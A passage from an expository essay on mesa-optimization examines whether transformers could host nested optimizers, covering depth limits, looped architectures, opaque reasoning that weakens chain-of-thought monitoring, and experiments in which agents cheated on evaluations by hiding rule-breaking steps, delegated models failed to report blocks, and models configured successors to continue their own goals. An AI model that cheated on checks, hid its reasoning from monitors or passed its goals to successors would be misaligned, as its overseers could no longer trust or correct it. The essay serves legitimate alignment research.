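The formula describes one design that works, but other designs can use fewer layers. For a two-layer inner network, it gives eight layers per step, but *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already shown how to approximate each step with two. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald and colleagues, 2022) showed that one layer per step is enough for a linear model.

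Wu and colleagues also prove that a transformer with standard softmax attention can approximate each step with four layers, however deep the inner network is. At four layers per step, a 61-layer network could fit 15 steps. The proof relies on a theorem that a suitable transformer exists for any sufficiently smooth function, and it doesn't give a practical design. Fitting a ten-layer calculation into four layers may require enormous width, and nobody has shown that a network of realistic size could do it.

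A more practical saving is to avoid gradient descent and test many simple optimizers at once. Suppose a network already has a routine for looking five moves ahead in an open grid. With four possible moves at each turn, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences. The routine picks the one that ends at the position (x, y) with the highest value of ax + by, where the numbers a and b define its criterion. The network could try 32 values of each number, which gives 1,024 combinations, and check which criterion would have chosen the best moves at 100 positions recorded earlier.

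If all of this happens in parallel, the depth is small:

- Scoring the end positions takes two steps, and finding the best of 1,024 takes ten.
- Checking the chosen move against the record takes one step, and adding up the results for 100 positions takes seven.
- Finding the best of the 1,024 criteria takes ten steps.
- Running the winning planner on the current position takes another twelve.

The total is 42 elementary steps, fewer than Redwood counts in a single layer of Gemma 3 1B. A real transformer would need several layers because it can't rearrange its operations freely, but it would still have enough depth. Width might be an obstacle, since the example involves about 105 million evaluations of end positions (1,024 × 1,024 × 100), though a cleverer design could share many of them.

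The saving comes from storing the look-ahead routine in the weights and choosing only a and b at run time. This falls slightly short of building a new optimizer, as does the network that guesses which goal a person in a maze is pursuing, although nobody would have specified the criterion the network ends up using. The limits on depth therefore favor this borderline case over an optimizer built from scratch.

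### Would training find such a design?

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training would find them. Wu and colleagues trained transformers to predict the outputs of three-, four- and six-layer networks from examples in the prompt. The transformers did about as well as networks trained directly on the same examples, but the researchers report that they "do not always achieve the theoretical construction". Similar accuracy doesn't show that the transformers trained an inner network during the forward pass, since they could have fitted the examples another way.

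The best evidence that training can find such a procedure is still that the trained weights in von Oswald and colleagues' linear models match weights constructed by hand. There is no comparable evidence that a trained transformer carries out the forward and backward stages for deeper inner networks.

In the graph-search experiments by Kim, He and colleagues, training found a shallow, parallel search, so limited depth need not rule out search. But larger models did no better on large graphs, so room was not the only obstacle. To produce a model that chooses among criteria, as in the example with a and b, training would have to find a parallel search and then a way of scoring many versions of it. That looks harder than learning one search, even if the finished design would fit in a few layers.

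### What models can do without written reasoning

Asking models to answer without a chain of thought is another way to judge how much computation fits in a forward pass. These tests measure what trained networks do within their depth, rather than what a circuit of that depth could do in principle.

AI models are quickly getting better at solving problems without writing out their steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this ability with mathematics problems, rated by how long they would take a strong competition student. Without written steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models the institute had tested managed at most about six minutes. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make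 AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without written steps if their perplexity is lower after pretraining. Some changes to the architecture also help. The researchers therefore expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

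The link with perplexity suggests that training can make better use of a network's layers, so results from older models are a poor guide to how much computation fits in one forward pass. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to do several steps of a written chain of thought in a single pass. Redwood points out that these models learn to do more with the same number of layers.

These measurements are weaker evidence about optimizers. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes may take a network only a few successive steps if it recognizes the type of problem or tries many approaches in parallel. The tests record whether the answer is right, not whether the network compared candidates to reach it. Redwood notes that the results also depend on how the testers get the model to answer. A model may perform below its ability when told to answer immediately, and training it on such questions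 may give it new abilities.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the forum writer draganover, collects evidence for the link with perplexity, but also notes reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token. If so, part of its improvement over earlier models may come from the extra serial steps. A stack of 60 layers run twice has about the same depth as a stack of 120, so the reports are compatible with the OpenAI chief scientist's statement that the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. By the formula of Wu and colleagues, even doubling the depth would make room for five steps of training on a ten-layer inner network instead of two.

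## Do recurrence, long contexts and written reasoning change the answer?

Recurrence, long contexts and written reasoning make a second optimizer more feasible, but not clearly more likely. Recurrence and written reasoning let a model take far more sequential steps than a single forward pass allows. Memory lets it reuse an optimizer without repeating the computation that found it, and a long context gives it more chances to do so. But these features also help a single stored search that the model can apply to new targets. A second level is most plausible in a chain of thought, where a model can compare several written procedures and follow the best one.

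### How much depth does recurrence add?

In a standard transformer, a result can return to the bottom layer only as text, so the number of layers limits how long the network can work without writing anything. Other designs send results back as activations, which people can't read directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated how depth grows in several of these designs.

A recurrent network passes a state from each token to the next. A chain of steps can go up through at most L layers and sideways through at most T tokens, so the depth is at most of order (L + T) log D, where D is again the number of activations. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Each forward pass adds its full depth to the chain, so the total depth grows in proportion to the number of passes.

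A memory that stores activations between separate runs removes the limit altogether. A later run can read a stored item, work on it and write it back, so the computation behind the item can keep growing. The limit remains if the memory consists of readable notes. It also remains with text diffusion, in which a model drafts many tokens at once and then revises them, as long as people can read each draft.

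Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* applies the same reasoning to looped transformers, whose total depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. The table compares these designs for a network with 60 layers and 10,000 tokens, leaving out the logarithmic factors.

| Design | Longest unread chain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Layers | 60 |
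| Looped transformer, 4 loops | Layers × loops | 240 |
| Recurrent across tokens | Layers + tokens | 10,060 |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 thoughts | Layers × thoughts | 60,000 |
| Persistent memory of activations | No fixed limit | – |

According to Wu and colleagues' formula, one step of training a ten-layer inner network takes 24 layers. The standard transformer in the table has room for two such steps, the looped one for ten, and the latent reasoner for 2,500. With thousands of steps, an inner network could develop much more than in a single pass.

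However, an inner network needs access to its weights as well as enough depth. A latent thought returns a single vector to the bottom layer. If that vector has 5,000 numbers, sending back every weight of a 125-million-parameter inner model, like the one Panigrahi and colleagues simulated, would take 25,000 thoughts. Higher layers can still read what they stored at earlier positions, but they can't restart the calculation from the bottom layer. A planner that needs only a few run-time numbers, such as the a and b that defined a criterion in the grid example, could easily fit them in one vector.

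Some recurrent designs also add less depth than the formula allows. Redwood reports that Kimi K3, an openly available Chinese model, has unusually high depth per layer because it uses a component called Gated DeltaNet. This component keeps a matrix S and, at each token, shrinks it slightly and then corrects it:

S → S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

Here k and v are a key and a value computed from the current token, and β sets the size of the correction. The correction is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖Sk − v‖². Each update is linear in S, so a computer can combine many of them in pairs, and the depth of the computation doesn't have to grow by one step per token.

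The developers of such a model have built a learner into its architecture, but what it learns is a matrix, which can't search.

### One block of layers, run many times

Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, survey designs in which a shared block of layers F repeatedly updates the activations h:

hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ),  with r running from 0 to R − 1.

A network that runs a block of L layers R times has a depth of RL layers but stores the weights of only L. Looping also feeds the activations at every position back into the start of the block, so it can carry far more intermediate results than a single latent thought can.

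Even so, loops do not fully replace written steps. Le and colleagues describe a construction by Saunshi and colleagues in which m loops reproduce the output of m steps of a chain of thought, but it needs m extra token positions, more activations at each position and more attention heads. A chain of thought gives a network space to store results as well as time to compute them, so a looped network has to store those results elsewhere.

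Looping also changes which solutions training favors. A looped transformer can rerun a stored routine, so it meets Vendrov's condition for expecting recursive search.

Saunshi and colleagues compared a looped model, which runs a 12-layer block twice, with an ordinary 24-layer model, training both on 250 billion tokens. The looped model averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for the ordinary one, but it was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40. This may be because having fewer weights leaves less room for facts and special-purpose heuristics, while repeating a procedure helps with reasoning.

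Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that looped transformers match standard ones at in-context learning with less than a tenth of the parameters, according to *Looped World Models* (2026). One would expect this result if in-context learning repeats a single improvement step many times.

This evidence is more favorable to one learned optimizer than to two, because a network can reuse the same search in every loop.

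Training many loops is also difficult. Huginn is a language model that repeats a four-layer block, and its developers sent gradients back through at most the last eight loops to save computation and memory. Every loop shares the same weights, so training still changes what the earlier loops do. But building an optimizer would require crediting an early loop for assembling something that becomes useful 20 loops later, and this training method has no direct way to do that. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes models that reason in their activations as fragile and hard to optimize, and cites a report that training a recurrent model can take as much computation as training an ordinary one ten times larger.

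The leading models seem to use looping sparingly, if they use it at all. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) describes reports that OpenAI used it in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited its use to keep the model's written reasoning legible. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that the model has three or four loops, based on OpenAI's statement about its total depth. It describes the loops as running within the processing of each token, with no extra state passing from one token to the next.

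The number of loops may be easy to change, however. The post reports that Huginn has run with as many as 64, which amounts to 256 layers of computation from its repeated block. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that OpenAI's statement would still be true if Astra had a depth "dial" currently set low. The post tentatively suggests that hundreds of loops would be impractical. If they were practical, the depth limits on a second optimizer would matter much less.

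### What memory adds

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a network that can store information as it runs is more likely to become a mesa-optimizer, because it can search for a good policy early on, save the result and then follow it. It could also store useful heuristics and look them up later, which would let a fairly simple learned algorithm produce complicated behavior.

Reusing a rule can save a lot of computation. Suppose finding a good rule for a type of subproblem takes 1,000 units of computation and applying it takes 10, while solving a subproblem without the rule takes 60. A network with no memory would have to find the rule again for each subproblem, using 1,010 units each time, so it would always do better without the rule. A network with memory only has to find the rule once, so M subproblems take 1,000 + 10M units with the rule and 60M without it. The rule therefore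 saves computation after 20 subproblems.

This argument applies to anything worth storing, and most such things are not optimizers. If a network faces the same maze again and again, the best thing to store is a table of moves. If it will face new mazes of a similar kind, a look-ahead rule is more useful. Even then, training could have put that rule in the weights, unless the new mazes call for a kind of look-ahead that was not useful in training.

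Meta-reinforcement learning trains networks by rewarding them for learning in this way. In *What is inner alignment?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes a version in which each training episode is a new task, such as an unfamiliar game. The network attempts the task several times and keeps its memory between attempts. Training rewards it for how well it does, so over many tasks it learns a reinforcement learning algorithm that runs in its activations.

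Leike then removes the reward signal at run time. In his toy example, a network chooses among slot machines that return a list of numbers o instead of a payout. The hidden reward is f(o), where f is the same function for every machine. During training, the developers calculate f(o) and use it to update the weights, but the network receives only o. To do well, it has to learn an approximation of f and use that to judge the machines.

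A network like this can be a learner whose mesa-objective is its approximation of f. Whether there is a second level depends on what the network learns for each task. For slot machines, it learns a choice such as "play the third machine", which involves no search.

Leike's other example is a language model trained to play new board games from written rules. It would need to work out the goal of each game and plan its moves. A single stored planner that takes its goal from the rules would be enough for this, so although this example sounds more like a second level, it doesn't require one.

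### Learning to learn within one context

A long context raises M, the number of subproblems over which a second optimizer's benefits could outweigh the resources it uses, but it adds very little depth. The question is whether a model can use a long run of tasks to improve how it learns, as well as to learn each task.

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, tested this with GPT-3. They gave it up to five small learning tasks in a row within one prompt, without changing its weights. In the first experiment, each task was to predict the output y of a "machine" from its input x, where the machine followed a noisy linear rule, y = ax + b. The model received five example pairs per task, one at a time, and predicted the next output as it went.

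GPT-3 began with a strong bias toward predicting positive outputs that rise with x, so the researchers chose rules with slopes around −2 and intercepts around −100. Over 100 simulations, the model's squared error fell as it received more examples within a task, which is ordinary in-context learning. Its error also fell from one task to the next. In a regression of the errors, the coefficients were −30.6 for the number of examples and −13.3 for the number of tasks, both statistically significant.

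To find out what had changed, they had the model make predictions before showing it any examples from a new task. After two tasks, it predicted falling lines with negative values. After three, its predicted intercept had moved towards −100.

The second experiment used pairs of slot machines in five imaginary casinos, with ten plays in each. GPT-3 again improved both within a casino and from one casino to the next. Its estimate of the average reward fell from about 545 points before the first casino to about 6.5 by the end, close to the true distribution. It also chose the machine with the higher estimated reward more consistently, and became slightly more likely to try a machine whose reward was uncertain. After four casinos, it did as well as a strategy of always choosing the machine that looks best.

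Another experiment used 42 real-world datasets, again with five tasks per prompt and five examples per task. With earlier tasks in the prompt, GPT-3 matched Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method. Most of the improvement was in its first guess, before it had seen any examples of the new task. Earlier tasks helped more when they resembled the new one. GPT-4 showed the same pattern, though it did slightly worse overall.

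Of the results in these experiments, this comes closest to a second level of learning. Gradient descent produced a network that learns in context, and experience within the context then changed how the network learned. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) describes in-context learning as an inner loop that emerges from the outer loop of training. On that description, learning across tasks in a prompt adds another loop between the two.

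A loop of learning is not necessarily an optimizer with its own criterion, though. A single statistical calculation can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model assumes that the slopes of different tasks vary around an unknown average with a variance of 1, and that its initial guess for the average is 0, also with a variance of 1. If it works out the slope of each task exactly, its best estimate of the average after n tasks is

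(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)/(n + 1).

If every slope is −2, the estimate is −4/3 (about −1.33) after two tasks and −10/6 (about −1.67) after five. The model starts each new task with a better guess and so learns it faster. But nothing here selects among learning algorithms, and the model's only objective throughout is accurate prediction.

The change of strategy in the casinos is harder to explain this way, because better expectations about rewards don't necessarily change how a player explores. Even so, GPT-3 could have been using a single strategy and changed one of its settings. Coda-Forno and colleagues measured behavior, not activations, so their results can't show whether GPT-3 compared strategies by any criterion.

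Researchers could look for a separate criterion by making two features coincide and then separating them. Suppose that in the first 50 casinos, the machine that pays more always has the steadier payouts, but in the next casino the steadier machine pays less. A model that had formed its own criterion might keep choosing the steadier machine even after many plays had shown that it pays less. A strong but mistaken expectation could have the same effect for a while, so researchers would also need to find the criterion in the activations and change it.

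Coda-Forno and colleagues used so few tasks mainly because of cost and the length of GPT-3's context. Newer models have much longer contexts. Gemma 3 27B accepts 131,072 tokens, which would hold more than 2,000 straight-line tasks if each takes about 60 tokens. That is over twice the threshold of 1,000 in the earlier illustration, but these tasks would not favor a second optimizer, because one stored fitting procedure handles them all. To favor one, the context would have to contain many subproblems that resemble each other but differ from anything the stored procedures do well. A long record of play in a newly invented game might qualify.

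### What written steps can compute

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves how much a chain of thought can add to a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and stores each number with a fixed number of bits. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are problems that circuits of reasonable size and constant depth can solve using NOT gates, and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs.

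With T written steps, the transformer can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. The number of activations per token needs to grow only logarithmically with input length. The model can write down the value of one gate at a time and use attention to look back at the values that feed into the next. The circuit's depth no longer matters, because a circuit with T gates has at most T in a row.

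A short chain of thought doesn't help nearly as much. Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer is still confined to AC⁰ if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) concludes, under different assumptions, that a logarithmic number of steps is not enough to decide, in general, whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. A number of steps proportional to the input length gives more power on problems that have to be solved in sequence.

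Li and colleagues tested this by training transformers on four tasks. One was to combine a series of permutations, which is like tracking a ball under a row of cups as someone swaps them. Another was to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division each time. Transformers that didn't write out their steps needed many layers for the sequential tasks or failed at them, while those that did needed only a small number of layers to succeed.

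Written reasoning thus removes the depth limit on planning, and on planning within planning, but the search still takes a lot of computation. In the grid example, the parallel search over 1,024 criteria involved about 105 million evaluations. A wide network might do these in a few layers, but writing even one token for each would take 105 million tokens.

Text can also carry only limited information back to the bottom layer. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so 1,000 tokens carry at most 17,000 bits. That is far too little to specify the weights of a useful neural network, but plenty to describe a procedure in words. For example, "look five moves ahead and step towards the square farthest from the origin" is enough to specify an optimizer because the model reading it already has most of the necessary skills. A second-level optimizer in text is therefore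 likely to be a short procedure that relies on abilities in the weights.

Li and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Ma and Sojoudi's proof about depth-first search is better evidence on that point. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could also reinforce search, since a model that proposes an approach, tests it and backtracks will sometimes succeed where a direct attempt fails.

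### A search procedure that a model writes and follows

Leike gives the example of a language model that, when asked to solve an optimization problem step by step, "will leverage a learned optimizer to make progress". He doesn't present evidence for this, and step-by-step writing need not involve search. A model might write out long division correctly without comparing any alternatives. But when the text lists options, scores them and picks one, the candidates and the criterion are written out, and the model meets the 2019 definition if the text really guides its answer.

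Suppose a user asks a model to load a series of vans, each of which can carry 10 kg, so that the parcels on board are worth as much as possible. The first van has four parcels to choose from:

| Parcel | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 kg | £40 | £5 |
| Q | 4 kg | £28 | £7 |
| R | 5 kg | £30 | £6 |
| S | 2 kg | £2 | £1 |

In the simplest case, the model writes, "Take the parcel with the highest value per kilogram that still fits, and repeat." It then follows this rule and loads Q and R, worth £58. The written rule is a weak optimizer, since it compares parcels by a score and picks the best. But the model recalled the rule as a well-known method rather than searching for it, so this is an example of the first level.

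Now suppose the model tries three rules on the first van before choosing one for the rest. Taking the most valuable parcel first gives P and S, worth £42. Taking the parcel with the highest value per kilogram first gives parcels worth £58. Taking the lightest parcel first gives S and Q, worth £30. The model keeps the second rule because it produced the highest total.

Here an outer search has selected an inner one with a different criterion. The outer search compares rules by total value, while the selected rule compares parcels by value per kilogram. The difference matters if the next van has a 6 kg parcel worth £30 and two 5 kg parcels worth £24 each. The rule takes the 6 kg parcel first, because it is worth £5 per kilogram and the others are worth £4.80. Nothing else then fits, so the load is worth £30, when the two 5 kg parcels would have made a load worth £48.

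This counts as a second-level optimizer under the definition used so far, but it is a borderline case because the model only selected among three rules that had all appeared in training. The same is true of a network that stores a look-ahead routine and selects its criterion at run time.

The reservation no longer applies if the model changes the method itself. After the bad result with the second van, it might try several amendments and find one that works on both vans, such as setting aside any parcel heavier than half the limit until it has considered the others. The amended procedure still loads Q and R into the first van for £58, and it loads the two 5 kg parcels into the second for £48. If the model then uses this procedure on the remaining vans, it is following an optimizer that its own search produced and that training never stored as a complete method. The procedure's immediate criterion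 is still value per kilogram, so it can fail again on a later van.

This is a very modest mesa-mesa-optimizer. Its only aim is to load a van, and the model can stop using it at any time. But the model only has to compare procedures as well as answers to produce it, which is sensible when a task repeats many times. This requires no unusual architecture or improbably complex machinery inside the activations.

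### Optimizers built with code

If the model passes its loading rule to a separate program, the optimizer becomes external, which *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* describes as the most likely route. The post describes a mesa-optimizer setting up a crude "virtual machine" inside a network and running another optimizer on it, but calls this incredibly unlikely. It predicts that new optimizers will instead come from resources that people give the model and that last longer than one forward pass, such as the ability to write and run programs.

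Code removes all the limits. A program can repeat a step millions of times, save its results to a file and run again on every new problem. Code also makes a new optimizer very easy for the model to create. If a van's load is chosen from 20 parcels, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible loads. Checking them all in text, at ten tokens each, would take about 10 million tokens. A script of a few lines can check them in seconds, and it can compare their total value instead of using value per kilogram as a substitute.

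A script that trains another neural network is more consequential. Like its developers, the model then chooses a loss function and leaves gradient descent to find the weights. In the post's evolutionary example, this leads to a level 3, where an AI that people built to maximize paperclips develops an optimizer with yet another objective. Anyone can read the loss function in the script, but if the new network is a mesa-optimizer, its mesa-objective will be as hard to find as that of the model that trained it.

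## Would a capable learned optimizer let a misaligned one arise beneath it?

A capable learned optimizer might well let a misaligned one arise, because it can be good at search without knowing what the search will return. An optimizer that designs a helper has good reason to give it the right goal and may have the skill to do so. But a learner that fits a policy to data and then runs it may never examine what the policy optimizes for. A mismatch between their goals often does little harm if the first optimizer can still overrule or replace the second.

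### The competence argument

*Alignment Problems All the Way Down* argues that a misaligned mesa-mesa-optimizer is likely to arise only when the mesa-optimizer is moderately capable. The post's premise is that a mesa-optimizer has a strong reason not to create a powerful optimizer whose goals differ from its own. A competent mesa-optimizer would therefore create another optimizer only on purpose, expecting it to serve the mesa-objective.

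On this view, a weak mesa-optimizer can't make another optimizer, and a highly competent one makes only optimizers that robustly share its objective. A mesa-optimizer of middling competence might be able to create an optimizer but not align it, or might not realize that creating it is a bad idea. The post compares this to people who develop a dangerous technology before they have the wisdom to control it. Because competence probably grows with training, a mesa-optimizer could enter this middle range partway through.

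The post illustrates the danger with a language model learning to classify scientific papers. The model develops a part that summarizes papers, and this part builds another model to describe equations in words. The summarizer trains the new model according to how good its descriptions seem. The new model might learn to write descriptions that are believable rather than accurate. Or it might have an unrelated aim, such as producing the longest possible text, and write good descriptions only until the summarizer depends on them.

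This scenario assumes that the model has some control over its own training, for example because its outputs become training data. Without that control, the new optimizer lasts only as long as the run that created it, and training can still correct the network that built it. A network whose capability is still middling when training ends is therefore more worrying than one that passes through that stage during training, because nothing corrects its weights afterwards.

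### Does the optimizer know what it is selecting?

A weak optimizer would need understanding to design another optimizer, but not to find one by search. Evolution produced humans without understanding minds, and gradient descent can produce a mesa-optimizer without representing what a goal is. The obstacle for a weak mesa-optimizer is therefore how little searching it can do in one run.

The claim about strong optimizers assumes that the optimizer represents its objective in a form it can pass on, and that it predicts or inspects what its search returns. The 2019 definition requires neither. A network can score policies by how quickly they reach (10, 10) without representing that this is its goal or that a policy could have a different one.

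Suppose the maze learner that fits a policy to a record of earlier wandering compares two rules, one that heads for (10, 10) and one that maximizes distance from the origin. If both rules reach the far corner in the same number of steps on this record, they tie. More computing power would let the learner test more policies on the record, but it would not break the tie. To do that, the learner would have to consider what each rule would do in a larger maze, and its scoring procedure doesn't include that step.

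Training can partly make up for this lack of foresight. If distance-maximizing rules often fail in the training mazes, gradient descent will favor learners that avoid them. Such a learner would be careful without understanding why, and only about the kinds of failure that occurred in training.

An optimizer that does reflect on its helpers may still fail to align them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that an agent may not fully understand its own goals. It also distinguishes subgoals that an AI sets up explicitly, which may be fairly easy to align, from the results of open-ended search. Once an agent no longer knows how to divide a problem further, it has to rely on trial and error, which may turn up something that optimizes for a different goal.

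Testing can't fully remove this risk. *Embedded Agency* describes programs that are supposed to print only 1, some of which print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The longest possible delay grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so no practical number of tests would rule out a late failure. The optimizer would have to understand the program, not just run it. It also can't predict everything its helper will do, because if it could, the helper would save it no work.

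According to a comment on *formal inner alignment prospectus*, an optimizer's search can go wrong even when its objective, prior assumptions and data are good, because "malign subagents may arise which manipulate that search".

A strong optimizer might also knowingly use a misaligned helper. The van-loading rule, for example, can miss the most valuable load, but it is quick, usually works and is easy to drop. So competence could guarantee at most that the optimizer limits the damage its helpers do.

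Even a learned optimizer that could not align another one would have a reason not to create it, because it might become a rival. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI considering whether to build a more capable AI is in the same position as humans, because the result may be a powerful competitor. He expects AI systems to recognize this danger before they can improve AI, and to be able to improve AI before they can align it, so they would hold back. However, many people recognize the danger and build more capable AI anyway. The argument also has little force when the new optimizer is much weaker than its maker, as most second-level optimizers would be, since a model has no reason to fear something like a rule for loading vans.

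### What models do with the models they train or direct

Recent experiments test parts of the competence argument on external optimizers, where researchers can see both levels. One part is whether a model would try to preserve its goals in a successor. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested this on five openly available models and on versions they had trained on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its goal or its preferences. The training data contained no wishes or intentions.

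In one scenario, the model has built a more capable successor and has to decide how to configure it. In 96% of responses, the original models configured the successor to follow the human operator. Versions trained to identify with their goal did so in 46% of responses and made the successor a continuation of themselves in 44%.

In another scenario, the model would leave no backup and could either pass its own goal or preferences on to its successor or give the successor different ones. The goal-identified versions passed on their own goal in 98% of responses. Hao and Ho asked the original models about preferences, and these models also passed on their own in 98% of responses. So models that readily defer to an operator may still favor their own preferences when they cannot defer.

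This is some support for the claim about incentives, though the models only chose from a list in a hypothetical situation. The scenario also assumes that the successor will turn out as the model chooses, which is what the competence argument needs to establish.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides better evidence about skill. In the study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, received scores from a separate evaluator and tried again. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each but could not revise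 their ideas after a trial.

Current models can therefore change another model's behavior in a chosen direction when someone else has defined the failure and built good tests for it. An optimizer inside a forward pass would have no such tests. Even with the tests, improvement on one did not carry over to others, so the agents had to optimize for several at once. Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, or by hiding a step that broke the rules.

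Supervision while a helper is working appears less reliable. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examines systems in which one language model directs another that looks things up. In one case, a website blocked the second model, which didn't report this, so the first kept sending it back to the same site. In another, the second model correctly gave a novel's publication year as 2016, but the first overruled it in favor of its own answer, 2022. A supervisor that misses failures and rejects correct answers would have trouble noticing a subtle difference between its helper's goals and its own.

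Reading a weaker helper's work can also change what a more capable optimizer pursues. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested models as agents in a simulated stock market. Models that kept to their assigned goal when they worked alone often abandoned it when they had to continue from a weaker agent's record of drifting. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The competence argument leaves out this effect because it assumes that the more capable optimizer shapes the less capable one.

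Some inheritance, however, requires no skill. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another's outputs picks up traits unrelated to their content. *Beyond Owls* (2026) gives the example of a model told to prefer owls. A second model, trained on number sequences the first had written, came to prefer owls as well. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the two models need not share initial weights, architecture or training data. A model that trains a helper on its own outputs might therefore pass on some of its preferences by accident, including ones its developers would not want. Such inheritance offers no protection against a misaligned helper when a search selects the helper purely by its score.

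### Must the chain of optimizers end somewhere?

*It Can't Be Mesa-Optimizers All The Way Down* argues from coherence, the idea that sufficiently strong optimizers tend to pursue a single consistent objective. If an optimizer keeps producing others that take over its resources and use them for different ends, the system as a whole isn't pursuing a single objective. Strong optimizers must therefore tend towards methods that don't produce adversaries, or at least don't let them take over.

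If a new optimizer displaces the one that created it, it faces the same risk from any optimizer it creates. Either the chain eventually reaches an optimizer that its creations never displace, or the displacements can continue forever and no goal is stable in the long run.

An optimizer that keeps creating others can stay in control in the long run without a perfect method, provided its risk of losing control falls fast enough. If the risk is 1% each time, its chance of still being in control after 100 creations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and this falls towards zero as the number grows. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves each time because the optimizer learns from experience, the total risk never exceeds 2%.

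The post suggests that the first outcome would be an existence proof of a process that doesn't continually generate adversaries. That would be limited comfort to developers, because the optimizer that finally keeps control might be the fifth in the chain, with a goal far from the one they intended. The argument also allows for any number of misaligned optimizers that never take over. It applies poorly to a network with fixed weights, where a run-time optimizer can keep control only until the run ends, unless it leaves something in memory or outside the network.

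The post's author worried that the argument might only restate the point that AI systems will have to solve alignment too. That seems right. If an optimizer stays in control because it can tell which of its creations will remain aligned with it in new conditions, it has solved its own alignment problem. The regress shows that a stable optimizer would need this ability, but it doesn't make a trained network more likely to have it.

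A commenter asked whether the human body is made of mesa-optimizers down to single cells, which sometimes compete with one another against the body's interests. The author replied that evolution produced both cells and people, so neither created the other in the relevant sense. The example still shows that a system can last a long time even when its parts' interests partly conflict.

Another commenter claimed that no self-modifying agent can have a coherent objective, because of the "Löbian obstacle". Löb's theorem implies that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore has difficulty proving that a successor with the same standards of proof will always act correctly.

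The claim is too strong. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can prove it is justified in activating the next, and their powers of deduction never fall below a set level. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

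They also sketch a proof about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once to maximize expected utility. For any policy in which the agent modifies itself, another policy produces the same outward behavior without the modification. If only outward behavior affects the outcome, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a realistic agent makes its decisions one at a time. Their first result for such an agent has to assume that its separate decisions are already well coordinated.

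These results concern an agent that decides whether to accept a change. A learner that runs the best-scoring policy makes no such decision, so the results don't show that it will keep or must lose its objective.

The same commenter's more practical objection was that even a successor that wants to be loyal has to decide what loyalty means. A successor that understands more than its creator did will meet situations where the creator's wishes don't clearly apply. This is a real problem for a broad aim such as helping people, but it hardly arises for an aim such as reaching (10, 10), which leaves little to interpret.

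### What does a second level add to the risk?

If the mesa-objective already differs from the base objective, developers have a problem whichever optimizer ends up in control. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* accepts this but compares the levels to a game of telephone, in which each retelling moves further from the original. In its evolutionary example, happiness and food still correlate fairly well with reproductive success, while the number of paperclips in the universe does not.

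A simple model shows how the drift could accumulate. Let Z₀, Z₁ and Z₂ be an option's scores on the base objective, the mesa-objective and the second-level criterion, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose each correlates 0.8 with the one above:

Z₁ = 0.8·Z₀ + 0.6·e₁

Z₂ = 0.8·Z₁ + 0.6·e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are independent errors with the same scaling. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

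Z₂ = 0.64·Z₀ + 0.48·e₁ + 0.6·e₂,

so the correlation between the second-level criterion and the base objective is 0.64.

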